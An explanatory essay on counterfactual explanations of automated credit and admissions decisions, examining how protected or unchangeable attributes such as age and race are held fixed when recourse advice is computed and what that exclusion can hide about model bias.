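# Age and other protected or unchangeable attributes in advice from counterfactual explanations: exclusion and its fairness risks

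## What is a counterfactual explanation, and how does it become advice?

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a person's data that would have changed a model's decision about that person. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using such explanations for automated decisions without disclosing the model's inner workings. In the paper's standard example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000.

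Most people who received that explanation would read it as advice and try to earn £45,000. Sometimes they would be right to. But the same method can also produce the explanation "had you been 50, you would have got the loan". Even if that is true and informative, a 25-year-old who needs the money this year can't act on it.

### Scores and thresholds

The model in such cases is usually a classifier, a rule that sorts people into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Its inputs, also called features, are facts the lender has on file about a person, such as income, debts and age. A computer normally fits the rule to records of earlier borrowers, adjusting the weight on each input until the results match reasonably well with who repaid. Many classifiers first compute a numerical score, and the decision depends on whether the score reaches a set threshold.

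Take an invented lender with this rule:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} + 0.1 \times \text{age} - 3 \times \text{debt} - 10$$

Income and debt are in tens of thousands of dollars, age is in years, and the lender approves anyone who scores 0 or more. Applicant A is 25, earns $40,000 and owes $10,000. A's score is 8 + 2.5 − 3 − 10 = −2.5, so the lender refuses.

A is 2.5 points short. Each extra year of age adds 0.1 points, so if only age changed, A would have to be 25 years older, at 50. With age held fixed, A needs $12,500 more income or about $8,333 less debt. Many combinations would also work, such as earning $5,000 more and owing $5,000 less. All of these are correct statements about the model, so there has to be some way of choosing which one A receives.

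### The search for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Write $x$ for the person's actual inputs, $x'$ for an altered set, $f$ for the model and $y'$ for the output the person wants. The computer then looks for

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and $d$ is the distance between the person's altered data and their real data. The computer solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ to increase the penalty for missing the target, and solves again until the output is close enough. Only the person's data change during this process, while the model's weights stay fixed.

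Everything then hangs on the distance. If the computer simply added up raw differences in years and dollars, 25 years would count as 25 and the raise as 12,500, and being 50 would win easily. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest, as a first choice, dividing the change in each input by a measure of how much that input varies:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the gaps between each person's value for that input and the median value in the data. A distance built from absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to explain.

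The scaling helps, but the search can still return a change in age. Suppose that among the lender's applicants the MAD is 10 years for age, $10,000 for income and $5,000 for debt. Being 50 is at distance 2.5, the smaller debt at about 1.7 and the raise at 1.25, so the search returns the raise. Now suppose a second lender uses the same scoring rule, but its applicants have more similar finances, with a MAD of $4,000 for income and $3,000 for debt. The raise is now at distance 3.1 and the smaller debt at 2.8, while being 50 is still at 2.5. The search therefore returns being 50, even though nothing about A or the scoring rule has changed.

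Distance is a rough proxy for effort here. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, note that a distance is usually the same in both directions, whereas spending money is easier than saving it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that scaling features by the spread of their values in the training data is not enough to make them comparable. The formula also doesn't distinguish inputs a person can change from those they can't. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, pointed out that the method could return a change to an immutable attribute. It had already returned changes of race in Wachter and colleagues' own test on law school data.

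### Understanding, contesting, changing

That result is less damning than it sounds, because advice is only one of three purposes that Wachter and colleagues give for an explanation. They say it can help the recipient understand why the decision was made, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to change to get a different result in future.

A cannot use the sentence about being 50 to change the result, but it helps A understand the refusal, since it shows that age counted and roughly how heavily. It may also be the most valuable thing A could learn for contesting the decision, if the law where A lives restricts the use of age in lending. The sentence about income is more broadly useful, because A can try to earn more and can also check whether the lender had the right salary on file.

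Advice is not the only reason people want explanations. In the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the assessment company had to disclose, among other things, which personal data it had used, such as date of birth, address and sex. The Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is nearly a counterfactual explanation, and its stated aims are to help the person understand and challenge the decision.

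US credit law has long required lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Barocas and colleagues describe such reasons as closer to a justification than to guidance. A lender may write "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" without saying how much more income would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation always includes the amount, which is a large part of why people are tempted to act on it.

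### What has to hold before a statement works as advice

Karimi and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes the situation a person needs to reach, from a recommendation, which describes the actions that would get them there. The two can differ considerably.

Barocas and colleagues describe a model with two inputs, income and length of employment, in which an applicant could qualify for credit with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. The advice "Increase your income by $5,000" is accurate about the model but misleading however the applicant plans to follow it. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant could qualify just by waiting. If they take a better-paid job now, their length of employment resets, and the higher salary may no longer be enough. If they stay in their job to get a raise, both inputs improve, so a raise of less than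 $5,000 could be enough.

However, the search treats each input as if it could change without affecting the others. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, conclude that without a causal account of how the inputs affect one another, counterfactual explanations are mainly useful for auditing a model, for instance for hidden bias, and much less useful for guiding people. Wachter and colleagues concede a similar point when they warn that unanticipated side effects of a change may undermine the guidance.

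The model also has to stay the same until the person comes back. Wachter and colleagues limit counterfactual advice to settings that change little over time and to models that the decision-maker freezes for the individual. They suggest that a company could commit by contract to grant the preferred outcome to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period.

Even then, a change can produce the desired prediction without altering the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, studied advice for lowering insurance premiums. For one flood policyholder, moving the insured contents to the upper floors cut the predicted loss ratio, a measure of expected claims, from 0.46 to 0.31. But the upper bound on the ratio after the move, at 80% confidence, was 0.56, which is worse than the original prediction. They then checked whether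 each recommendation's upper bound stayed within the target. On synthetic driving data, only 0.2% to 3.8% of recommendations passed, depending on the technique that produced them. Loan applicants are in a somewhat better position because the model's output is the lender's decision. If the model stays the same, a change that reverses its output does secure the approval, though it doesn't necessarily make the applicant more likely to repay.

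Ustun and colleagues use "recourse" for a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) instead uses it for the altered set of inputs, provided that the set leaves immutable attributes alone, respects other limits on what can change, and is close to the original with few inputs altered. It is simpler to keep "recourse" for the ability and call the recommended changes "advice".

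### Which inputs can a person change?

Ustun and colleagues distinguish several kinds of input. Some are immutable, and age is their example. Some are conditionally immutable, meaning that they can change only from certain values or in one direction. For example, a person can earn a doctorate but can't go back to not having one. Marital status can change, but a bank should not advise people to marry or divorce, so Ustun and colleagues class it as an input that should not be considered actionable. The remaining inputs, such as income or the number of credit cards, are actionable because the person can change them and it is reasonable to ask them to.

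Some inputs are hard to classify as changeable or immutable. Karimi and colleagues give age as an example of an input that can only increase. A will be 50 one day but can't make that happen sooner, so for the purpose of advice, age belongs with the immutable inputs. Karimi and colleagues also describe inputs such as a credit score, which a person can't set directly but which changes as a result of other things, like paying debts on time.

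What counts as actionable also depends on the person. According to Budde and colleagues, early work on recourse ruled out inappropriate changes, such as a lower age or a different race, for everyone. They argue that this is too coarse, and that some applicants cannot change even their income or the size of the loan they request.

Whether an attribute can be changed is a separate question from whether the law protects it. A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law limits differential treatment, and only some protected attributes are immutable. *ElliCE* (2026), a method for generating advice, counts historical records as immutable alongside demographic characteristics. Nobody can undo a past default, for example, but no discrimination law protects people who have one. Religion is legally protected, even though people can change it.

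| Input | Can the applicant change it? | Protected attribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | No | Yes |
| Past default | No | No |
| Religion | Yes, but a lender may not reasonably ask | Yes |
| Marital status | Yes, but a lender may not reasonably ask | Yes, in US lending |
| Holding a degree | Only from "no" to "yes" | No |
| Income, debt | Usually | No |

Blocking changes to every immutable input does not prevent advice to change religion, since a person can change their religion. A developer who instead blocks changes to every protected attribute may still give advice that is impossible to follow, such as not having defaulted on a loan four years ago.

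### Three ways of leaving age out

When a lender says that it "leaves age out", it could mean any of three things, and they have quite different consequences for A.

The lender could remove age from the model, but it would then have to refit the rule on the remaining inputs, because deleting only the age term would lower A's score from −2.5 to −5 and lower everybody else's as well. The refitted rule will have different weights, so it may approve some people whom the old rule refused and refuse some whom the old rule approved. A could be approved or refused.

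The lender could instead keep age in the model and hold it fixed when computing advice. A's score is still −2.5 and the refusal stands, but the search can no longer return "be 50", so the lender tells A about the $12,500 or the $8,333 instead. Age still affects both amounts, because a person of 50 with A's income and debt scores 0 and needs no advice.

Or the lender could leave age out of the explanation that A receives. This is a decision about disclosure, and it can produce false advice if the lender confuses it with holding age fixed. Wachter and colleagues observe that a squared distance tends to spread a change over many inputs. Suppose that such a search returns "aged 35 and earning $47,500", which scores exactly 0. An employee deletes the part about age and writes to A that $7,500 more income would have been enough. That is false, because a 25-year-old who earns $47,500 and still owes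 $10,000 scores −1, and the lender would refuse again.

Conversely, a lender can hold age fixed in the search, give A the correct figure of $12,500, and still disclose that the same finances would have been enough at age 50. A can't act on the fact about age, but might well want to use it to contest the decision.

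## Why should advice leave out what a person cannot change, and what can that hide?

The simplest reason to leave age out of advice is that nobody can change their age. Advice such as "be 50" can also take the place of advice that a person could follow. If the lender reports only the nearest change, and that is a change in age, applicant A never learns that a $12,500 raise would also have worked. Ustun and colleagues point out that such an answer doesn't show that A has no options, because there may be a feasible change that the search didn't return.

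Wachter and colleagues noticed a similar weakness and proposed giving people several counterfactual explanations instead of one. That would help A, who would probably see the raise on the list, but A would still have to work out which items were advice.

### Why it matters to have something to do

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, start from the fact that people pursue long-term goals through chains of steps. Someone may want a loan to buy a car, the car to get a better-paid job, and the job to support a family. If the loan is refused, the chain breaks. They cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs. People have little reason to make long-term plans if they can't count on some way to fix such setbacks.

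Venkatasubramanian and Alfano value recourse as a standing assurance, which they consider worth more than reversing any one decision. They compare it to friendship, because a friend would also help you in situations that haven't come up yet. Their second argument is based on dignity rather than benefits. Respecting people means treating them as able to plan their own lives, and people can plan better under rules they understand.

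By this standard "be 50" is useless, since it can't be a step in any plan A makes. That is a reason to give A usable advice, but it gives the lender no reason to conceal that age counted. Someone making a plan may well want to know that this lender marks young people down, because they could then apply to a different one.

Advice can also be demeaning. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a would-be pilot with poor eyesight whose only way to qualify is risky surgery. Recommending the surgery implies that a person who declines it has only themselves to blame. This reasoning applies less well to age, because nobody blames a 25-year-old for being 25. "You would have qualified if you were white" is insulting instead because it reveals that the person's race counted against them and phrases this as a suggestion. Better wording would remove the suggestion, but race would still have counted against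 them.

### How people react to advice they can use

Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, tested whether people prefer explanations they can act on. They asked 138 people to imagine applying for a home loan at five banks that each used an AI system and refused them. One rejection letter gave no reason. Two gave only a reason, either insufficient income or an insufficient bank balance. The last two advised the applicant that they would have a better chance with 10% more monthly income, or by asking for a loan 10% smaller.

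On a five-point scale, participants rated the fairness of the decision at about 2.1 when the letter gave no reason, 3.0 when it gave a bare reason and 3.3 when it gave advice. Most of the gain therefore came from giving any reason. Langer and Valera acknowledge that advice may have scored higher partly because it told people more about how the system worked.

The researchers had expected participants to prefer advice to request a smaller loan over advice to earn a higher income, because a smaller loan is easier to arrange. Participants did rate it as easier to act on, by about 0.4 points, but they didn't rate the decision as significantly fairer, and they found the bank slightly less attractive. This makes sense, since people usually ask for a particular amount because they need it.

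All the letters listed age among the data the applicant had supplied, but none gave age as a reason. The study supports giving people usable advice, but it didn't test how they would react to "you would have been approved at 50", or whether mentioning age alongside usable advice would do any harm. The closest evidence is an earlier study that Langer and Valera describe, in which participants thought it impolite to tell people to change jobs to earn more.

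Reactions may also depend on who is judging. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) developed a way to rate how usable an explanation is and found that participants' roles significantly affected their ratings. A loan officer may therefore misjudge what an applicant would find helpful.

### Age, degrees, marriage and names

Developers usually treat age as immutable, though it changes for everyone at the same rate. "Stay in your job for six more months" is ordinary advice, even though it also amounts to waiting. Suppose a different model adds points at 50, and an applicant is two months short of that birthday. "Apply again in two months" is probably the best advice for that applicant, provided the lender keeps the same model. Advice to wait until 50 would be useless to A, who is 25 years short of that age.

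Even for A, though, holding age fixed is slightly wrong. If A takes two years to get a raise, A will be 27 by then and will need $11,500 more income, not $12,500. This error is harmless, but if the model subtracted points for age, holding age fixed would set the target too low. A could then spend two years reaching it, and the lender would refuse again. It would be more accurate to increase age by the time it takes to follow the rest of the advice.

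Venkatasubramanian and Alfano point out that changes which are possible separately may not be possible together. Someone could leave work, borrow money and take a master's degree, or they could work overtime and pay down their debts. Advice to get a degree while also reducing debt might be impossible to follow.

Another reason for a bank not to recommend marriage is that it requires someone else's consent. But an applicant who is already engaged might want to know that the bank treats married people differently, and the bank could disclose this without making a recommendation.

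Names are an even harder case. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of an African-American job-seeker who changes their name so that employers will take their CV seriously. A developer who blocked changes to race but forgot about names could end up recommending such a change. A name is relevant only in the sense that it affects the output, not in the sense that it should. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think the applicant may be justified in changing it because the classifier is so unfair. That reason would not justify the employer in suggesting the change.

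### Who should decide what counts as changeable?

Some people may also be unable to change inputs that look easy to change. Ustun and colleagues illustrate their method with options for a refused applicant, including reducing debt and opening savings and retirement accounts. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano object that some Americans owe so much in student loans, at such high interest, that they may never pay the debt down, and US bankruptcy law rarely lets them discharge it. An undocumented immigrant may not be able to open the accounts.

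They conclude that computer scientists shouldn't settle these questions alone, and propose panels of experts and people with a stake in the decisions, while admitting that such panels can get things wrong. A panel seems well placed to decide what a lender should never recommend, such as a divorce, but it is less likely to know whether a particular applicant can work more hours. For these individual limits, Langer and Valera suggest letting applicants enter what they can't change, so that the system can offer different advice.

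### Five law students

Leaving immutable attributes out of advice may lose more than it has seemed to so far, because a sentence that is useless as advice can still be evidence about the model.

Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, law school entrance exam (LSAT) score and race. They chose a dataset on which models tend to become biased against black students. For five students, they then searched for the smallest change to these inputs that would make the predicted grade exactly average, which was 0 on their scale.

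The data record race as 0 for white and 1 for black. An unrestricted search treated this as an ordinary number and returned values such as 0.1 and 0.2, which don't describe anybody. When Wachter and colleagues restricted race to 0 or 1, they got these results:

| Student | Earlier grades | LSAT | Race | Predicted score | Nearest change to reach 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 39.0 | White | 0.17 | LSAT of 34.0 |
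| 2 | 3.7 | 48.0 | White | 0.54 | LSAT of 32.4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black | −0.77 | LSAT of 33.5, and white |
| 4 | 2.4 | 28.5 | Black | −0.83 | LSAT of 35.8, and white |
| 5 | 2.7 | 18.3 | White | −0.57 | LSAT of 34.9 |

The search changed both black students' race to white and left the white students' race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues tried several distance formulas, and this pattern held whether or not they rescaled the inputs.

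The table also lets us estimate how much race affects the prediction. For the three white students, only the exam score changes, and each exam point adds about 0.034 to the prediction. Student 3 gains 5.5 exam points, which add about 0.19, but is 0.77 short of average, so the change of race must add the other 0.58. The same calculation for Student 4 also gives 0.58. In this model, being black lowers a student's prediction by about as much as losing 17 exam points.

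Suppose an adviser follows the case for exclusion and holds race fixed. If exam points are worth the same for black students, Student 3 needs about 22 more, for a score of about 50, which is higher than any other student's in the table. This advice is accurate and doesn't mention race. Student 3 could easily conclude that their exam result was terrible, when they have better grades and a better exam score than Student 5, a white student for whom the model predicts a *higher* mark.

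### What it means when race doesn't appear

If the nearest counterfactual changes someone's race, race affected that person's prediction. Changing race adds to the distance, so if race made no difference, a counterfactual that left it unchanged would be nearer. But Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

One reason is that a search for improvements won't return a change that gives up an advantage. The model favours white students, so changing the race of Student 5, who is white, would only make the prediction worse. People whom a model favours because of their race or age therefore learn nothing about that advantage from their own explanations.

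Advice can also leave out race or age because some other change is nearer. The two invented lenders who share a scoring rule but have different applicants are an extreme case. With the first lender's distances, gaining a point through income always takes a smaller change than gaining it through age, so the nearest change for every refused applicant is a raise. With the second lender's distances, the nearest change is always to be older, as long as the search puts no limit on age. Both lenders give age the same weight, but an auditor who counted how often age came up would find it in the advice to none of the first lender's refused applicants and all of the second's.

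Finally, the developer may have ruled the attribute out in advance. If the search holds age fixed, age can't appear in the advice, however much it affects the decision. Age also can't appear if the model never receives it as an input, though other inputs may carry some of the same information.

Even when race does appear, the inference depends on the search having found the nearest change. In the law school experiment, the unrestricted search moved Student 5's race from 0 to 0.1 and raised the exam score to 35.8. The restricted search found a smaller change, raising the score to only 34.9 and leaving race alone, so the first answer wasn't the nearest. The 0.1 looks like the result of an imprecise calculation and shouldn't be treated as meaningful.

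### Using counterfactuals to look for bias

Despite these limits, counterfactual explanations can expose a biased model. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) draw on earlier work by their co-author Goethals and give the example of a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after discovering that it was biased against women. They argue that counterfactual explanations could have revealed the bias if gender or words associated with women had kept appearing in them.

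This claim about what might have happened is plausible, though nobody ran the test on Amazon's tool. The part about words is especially useful because a CV-screening model may have no input for gender, so an auditor who looked only for gender would find nothing. If the auditor saw that removing the name of a women's college often reversed the decision, they would know what to investigate next.

How often an attribute appears in explanations depends on the distance formula as well as on the model, as the two lenders show. A high count is a good reason to investigate, but a low count doesn't rule out bias. Wachter and colleagues themselves think that large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias.

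Greene and colleagues cite a definition under which a classifier discriminates if it gives different labels to two people who differ only in gender or some other improper characteristic. An auditor can test for this more directly, without a distance formula, by changing only that input for each applicant and recording whether the decision changes.

For the invented lenders, being 25 adds 2.5 points to an applicant's score and being 50 adds 5. Anyone whose score without the age term is between −5 and just under −2.5 is therefore refused at 25 but approved at 50. A, at −5, is on the edge of that range. The range is the same for both lenders, and only the number of applicants within it can differ. This test would also have revealed the effect of race on Student 5's prediction, which the search for the nearest change did not find.

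### Can audits and advice use separate searches?

If a direct test works better, perhaps excluding age from advice has no drawback. An auditor can vary age to find out whether it matters, while the lender holds it fixed when advising A. Ustun and colleagues would presumably agree, since they say the changes their method recommends aren't meant to reveal how a model works or the main reasons for its prediction.

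It is right to separate advice from the audit, because they have different purposes and a search designed for one will often give bad results for the other. But the audit also has limits.

Changing a single input can produce a person who couldn't exist. If an auditor takes a 60-year-old with a 35-year credit history and changes their age to 25, the model has to score someone who started borrowing ten years before they were born. Its training data contains no cases like that, so its output may not mean much. Wachter and colleagues warn, in discussing images, that a counterfactual should come from a possible world as well as a near one, and the warning applies here too.

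Another limitation is that the direct test detects only direct use of the attribute. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Unfairness*, distinguish counterfactual explanations from *counterfactual fairness*, which requires a decision to stay the same in a hypothetical world where the person belongs to a different group. Checking this takes more than editing one field in a record, because if A had been born 25 years earlier, A would probably also have a different salary and different debts. Working out those differences requires a causal account of the inputs, and two auditors could easily disagree about it.

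The most serious limit of an audit is that its results go to whoever commissions it, which may well be the lender, while A receives only the advice. If the lender never publishes the audit, or never runs one, the sentence "you would have been approved at 50" may have been A's only clue that age counted. As Wachter and colleagues note, this wouldn't prove that the lender broke the law, because using the attribute may be legally justified, but it would give A something to ask about.

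Records can also be wrong. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano distinguish recourse in the narrow sense, where people change their circumstances, from appeal, where they get the lender to correct its data. A can't change their age, but the lender could have the wrong date of birth, and an explanation that omits age would not prompt A to check it.

Separate searches solve the technical problem, but A still needs to receive both results. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano consider a similar case, in which even the easiest way to reverse a decision is too burdensome. They would still describe it to the person, but state clearly that it probably isn't worth pursuing. A lender could disclose the effect of A's age in the same way, alongside the advice. This would take little effort, but Langer and Valera's letters leave open whether applicants would find it helpful or insulting.

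### Is a counterfactual fair if it doesn't mention protected attributes?

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) set out formal properties that methods for producing counterfactual explanations can have, and prove which are compatible. They also review other properties from the literature, including fairness: "A counterfactual is fair if it does not refer to protected features." Like making few changes or using only changeable inputs, this property helps to select among the many possible counterfactuals.

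The definition is mostly sensible as a rule for selecting advice. It would block "be white", "be 50" and, at least where the law protects marital status, "get divorced", but not "change your name".

Leaving a protected attribute out of the advice does not show that the person was treated fairly. The lender can leave age out of every applicant's advice by holding it fixed in the search, without changing any decisions. If this were the test of fairness, Student 3's advice to score about 50 on the exam would count as fair, although the model takes off the equivalent of 17 exam points for being black.

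The definition that Amgoud and Cooper record applies to explanations. They credit it to two earlier works, but one of these, the paper by Kusner and others that introduced counterfactual fairness, sets a condition on decisions. As Wachter and colleagues describe it, the decision must stay the same if the same person had a different race or sex. An auditor can't test this without a counterfactual that refers to race or sex.

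If changing race alone never alters a decision, the nearest counterfactual will never change race, because doing so would add distance without helping to change the decision. A model that ignores race therefore produces explanations that leave race unchanged and are fair in the recorded sense, but a model that uses race can produce them too, as it did for Student 5.

Amgoud and Cooper also remark that the fairness of explanations can be used to evaluate the fairness of decisions. This can work only if the search was free to change protected attributes. A developer who filters out every counterfactual that mentions race can't cite the absence of race as evidence about the model. To use the property for both advice and evaluation, the developer would have to run the unrestricted search first, record how often it changed a protected attribute, and apply the filter only to the advice the applicant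 receives.

Amgoud and Cooper point out that a method restricted to changeable inputs may find no counterfactual at all. If nothing but a different age would reverse a lender's decision, the lender has no advice to give the applicant. It must either say that age was decisive or offer no counterfactual explanation.

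## How is age held fixed when advice is computed?

Developers hold age fixed by still using it to compute the score but not letting the search change it. They have to build this restriction into the search, because if they let the search run freely and then discard an answer that changes age, applicant A gets no advice, even though a raise would have worked.

Ustun and colleagues make the restriction part of an optimisation problem. Their method is for linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, as the invented lender's rule does. They write $x$ for a person's inputs, $a$ for a list of changes to them, and $A(x)$ for the action set, which contains every change that counts as feasible for that person. The computer then solves

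$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = +1,\quad a \in A(x)$$

where +1 stands for approval. In other words, it looks for the cheapest feasible change that gets the person approved. Wachter and colleagues' formula has nothing like $A(x)$, which is why it could return "be 50".

The action set specifies the permitted changes to each input. For age, the only permitted change is zero, so $a_{\text{age}} = 0$. For a conditionally immutable input, such as holding a doctorate, the permitted changes depend on the person's current value. The action set can also rule out impossible values, such as half a credit card.

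### What the computer solves

Ustun and colleagues turn this into an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For each actionable input, the developer lists the possible changes, such as $5,000 or $10,000 more income, and works out the cost of each in advance. Every change on the list gets a switch that is either 0 or 1, and so does "no change". Exactly one switch per input must be on. A general-purpose program called a solver then looks for the cheapest combination of switches that satisfies

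$$\sum_{j \in J_A} w_j a_j \ \ge\ -\sum_{j} w_j x_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight on input $j$, and $J_A$ is the set of actionable inputs. The left side is the number of points the person gains from the changes. The right side is the number of points they are short, which depends on all the inputs and the rule's constant term. Age is therefore missing from the left side but still counts on the right. For A, with money in tens of thousands of dollars, the condition is

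$$2\,a_{\text{income}} - 3\,a_{\text{debt}} \ \ge\ 2.5$$

For a 50-year-old with the same finances, the number on the right would be 0.

In the experiments, a commercial solver found the easiest change, or proved that no feasible change would work, in less than a tenth of a second.

### Measuring cost in percentiles

The solver also needs a measure of how hard each change is, called its cost. Ustun and colleagues suggest two formulas, both based on percentiles, which give a person's position among everyone the model applies to. The first is the largest percentile shift in any single input. If the lowest possible value is 0.25, the person must move at least one input by 25 or more percentiles to be approved.

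The second formula is meant for choosing advice. It adds up a cost for each input:

$$\text{cost}(a; x) = \sum_{j \in J_A} \left| \log \frac{1 - Q_j(x_j + a_j)}{1 - Q_j(x_j)} \right|$$

$Q_j$ gives the share of people at or below a certain value. (The paper prints the formula without absolute-value bars, which would give upward moves a negative difficulty score.) Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income has a difficulty score of about 0.11, while moving from the 90th to the 95th scores 0.69, reflecting the idea that a change gets harder the higher a person already is. By default, the formulas treat equal percentile shifts in different inputs as equally hard, though an expert can adjust this.

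Suppose that the invented lender allows changes in steps of $5,000. A's income is at the 45th percentile, and $5,000 more would take it to the 52nd, or $15,000 more to the 65th. A's debt is at the 60th percentile. Paying off half would take it to the 50th, and paying off all of it to the 20th. A then has these options:

| Change | Points gained | Largest percentile shift | Cost by the second formula |
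|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 more income and $5,000 less debt | 2.5 | 10 | 0.36 |
| $15,000 more income | 3.0 | 20 | 0.45 |
| $10,000 less debt | 3.0 | 40 | 0.69 |

The raise is $15,000 rather than $12,500 only because the grid's steps are coarse. Ustun and colleagues show that a fine enough grid avoids this problem. Like the MAD distance, these costs depend on who else is applying, but no set of applicants could make the search return a change in age.

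### A list of alternatives

To produce more than one option, the computer finds the easiest change, adds a constraint that forbids changing the same combination of inputs, and solves the problem again. It stops when it has enough options or when no combination is left. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list a *flipset*. A's flipset would be the three rows of the table, in that order.

They tried this on data from 30,000 credit card holders, with inputs that included age, marital status, education, spending and payments. One refused person got a flipset with five options. The person could increase their most recent payment from $0 to $790, pay $515 and have a zero balance in two of the last six months instead of one, or leave the payment at $0 and have a zero balance in four of those months. The other two options combined a payment with one fewer month of low spending. Age and marital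 status couldn't appear because neither was actionable.

A flipset lists only the inputs that should change, and Ustun and colleagues warn that this can mislead people. A lender could again refuse someone who follows the advice exactly but also changes an input that isn't on the list. The researchers suggest telling people which other inputs must stay the same, or recommending slightly larger changes to leave a margin.

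Fixing age also doesn't ensure that the rest of the advice is sensible. In another experiment, Ustun and colleagues treated every input as actionable except age and number of dependants. The flipset for a 28-year-old included raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from 0 to 1. Presumably the model had given that input a weight with the wrong sign, which can happen when several inputs measure nearly the same thing. A rule against increasing late payments would have blocked this advice, but a developer has to think to add it.

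### Zeroing the gradient, projecting and filtering

The integer program requires a linear classifier. For neural networks and other more complicated models, developers usually restrict the search in another way.

Many searches use the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if each input changed slightly. The computer repeatedly moves all the inputs a small step in the direction that most improves the result. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes how to restrict such a search. The developer can keep age fixed by setting its part of the gradient to zero. The developer can also zero the gradient in only one direction, so that education can go up but not down. If a step takes an input outside its permitted range, the computer moves it back to the nearest permitted value, which is called projection.

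*ElliCE* uses both techniques. Its aim is to find advice that would still work if the lender replaced its model with another that fits the data almost as well. One example comes from German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applicants, with amounts in Deutsche Marks:

| Input | Applicant | Unrestricted search | Restricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 44 | 54.06 | 44 |
| Loan amount | 10,127 | 7,584 | 7,073 |
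| Loan duration (months) | 48 | 37.09 | 34.7 |
| Number of credits | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Telephone | None | None | Registered |

The unrestricted answer is useless as advice, because the applicant can't become ten years older or take out 0.29 of a loan. With age fixed, the applicant has to borrow 511 marks less than the unrestricted answer suggests, repay the loan about 2.4 months sooner, and register a telephone. Some increase in the overall change required is unavoidable, since ruling out options can never make the smallest sufficient change smaller. However, the restricted search also tried to change as few inputs as possible, so the fixed inputs may not account for the whole difference.

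The example also shows how much the advice depends on which attributes the developer chooses to fix. *ElliCE* fixed the purpose of the loan, a new car, although the applicant could presumably buy a used one. It left the telephone attribute free to change, so the advice could include registering a telephone, which would be an odd suggestion from a bank.

Filtering suits methods that pick a real person from the data instead of inventing new inputs. Fernandes Machado and Huang had to add filtering to two existing methods for their insurance study because neither could hold an input fixed. For one method, they kept only the people who matched the policyholder on every immutable category and were close enough on immutable numbers such as age. They then replaced those numbers with the policyholder's own and checked the prediction again.

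Restoring a person's original values can change the prediction, so any method that does this needs to check the prediction afterwards. Suppose the invented lender's records contain a 26-year-old who earns $52,000 and owes $10,000. That person scores exactly 0, so the lender approves them. If the search uses them as a model for A but changes their age to 25, the score falls to −0.1, and the advice to earn $52,000 would narrowly fail. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) also restores original values at the end. It adds random noise to the person's data, removes the noise step by step while steering towards the desired result, and puts back the immutable inputs in the final step.

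Filtering may also find nobody similar enough in the data. When this happened, Fernandes Machado and Huang accepted people who matched on as many immutable categories as possible, rather than all of them. A candidate found this way may differ from the policyholder in something the policyholder can't change.

### Why freezing one input isn't enough

All these techniques can keep age at 25 while changing other inputs in ways that would take years. For example, the search might return advice that A should have five more years of account history and still be 25.

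Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, list constraints that tie inputs together. Some prevent contradictions, for example by making sure that a person is either married or single and that someone without a job works zero hours. Their example involving age is

$$a_{\text{years at residence}} \ \le\ a_{\text{age}}$$

A person's years at an address or years of account history can't increase by more than their age does. The constraint is an inequality because someone who moves house gets older without adding years at the old address.

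If the developer also sets $a_{\text{age}} = 0$, years at residence can't increase. This makes the advice consistent, but the search can no longer return the option of staying at the same address for another six months, which might be the easiest one. The developer can avoid this by letting age increase with the waiting time, but then needs to cap the wait, or the search could again produce advice that requires A to be 50.

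Suppose the invented lender also gave 0.4 points for each year of account history, and A were still 2.5 points short. A search that froze age but let account history grow would recommend a wait of 6.25 years. But each year of waiting would add 0.4 points for account history and 0.1 for age, so five years would be enough. Few people would wait that long for a loan, but the same error can affect someone only a few months short.

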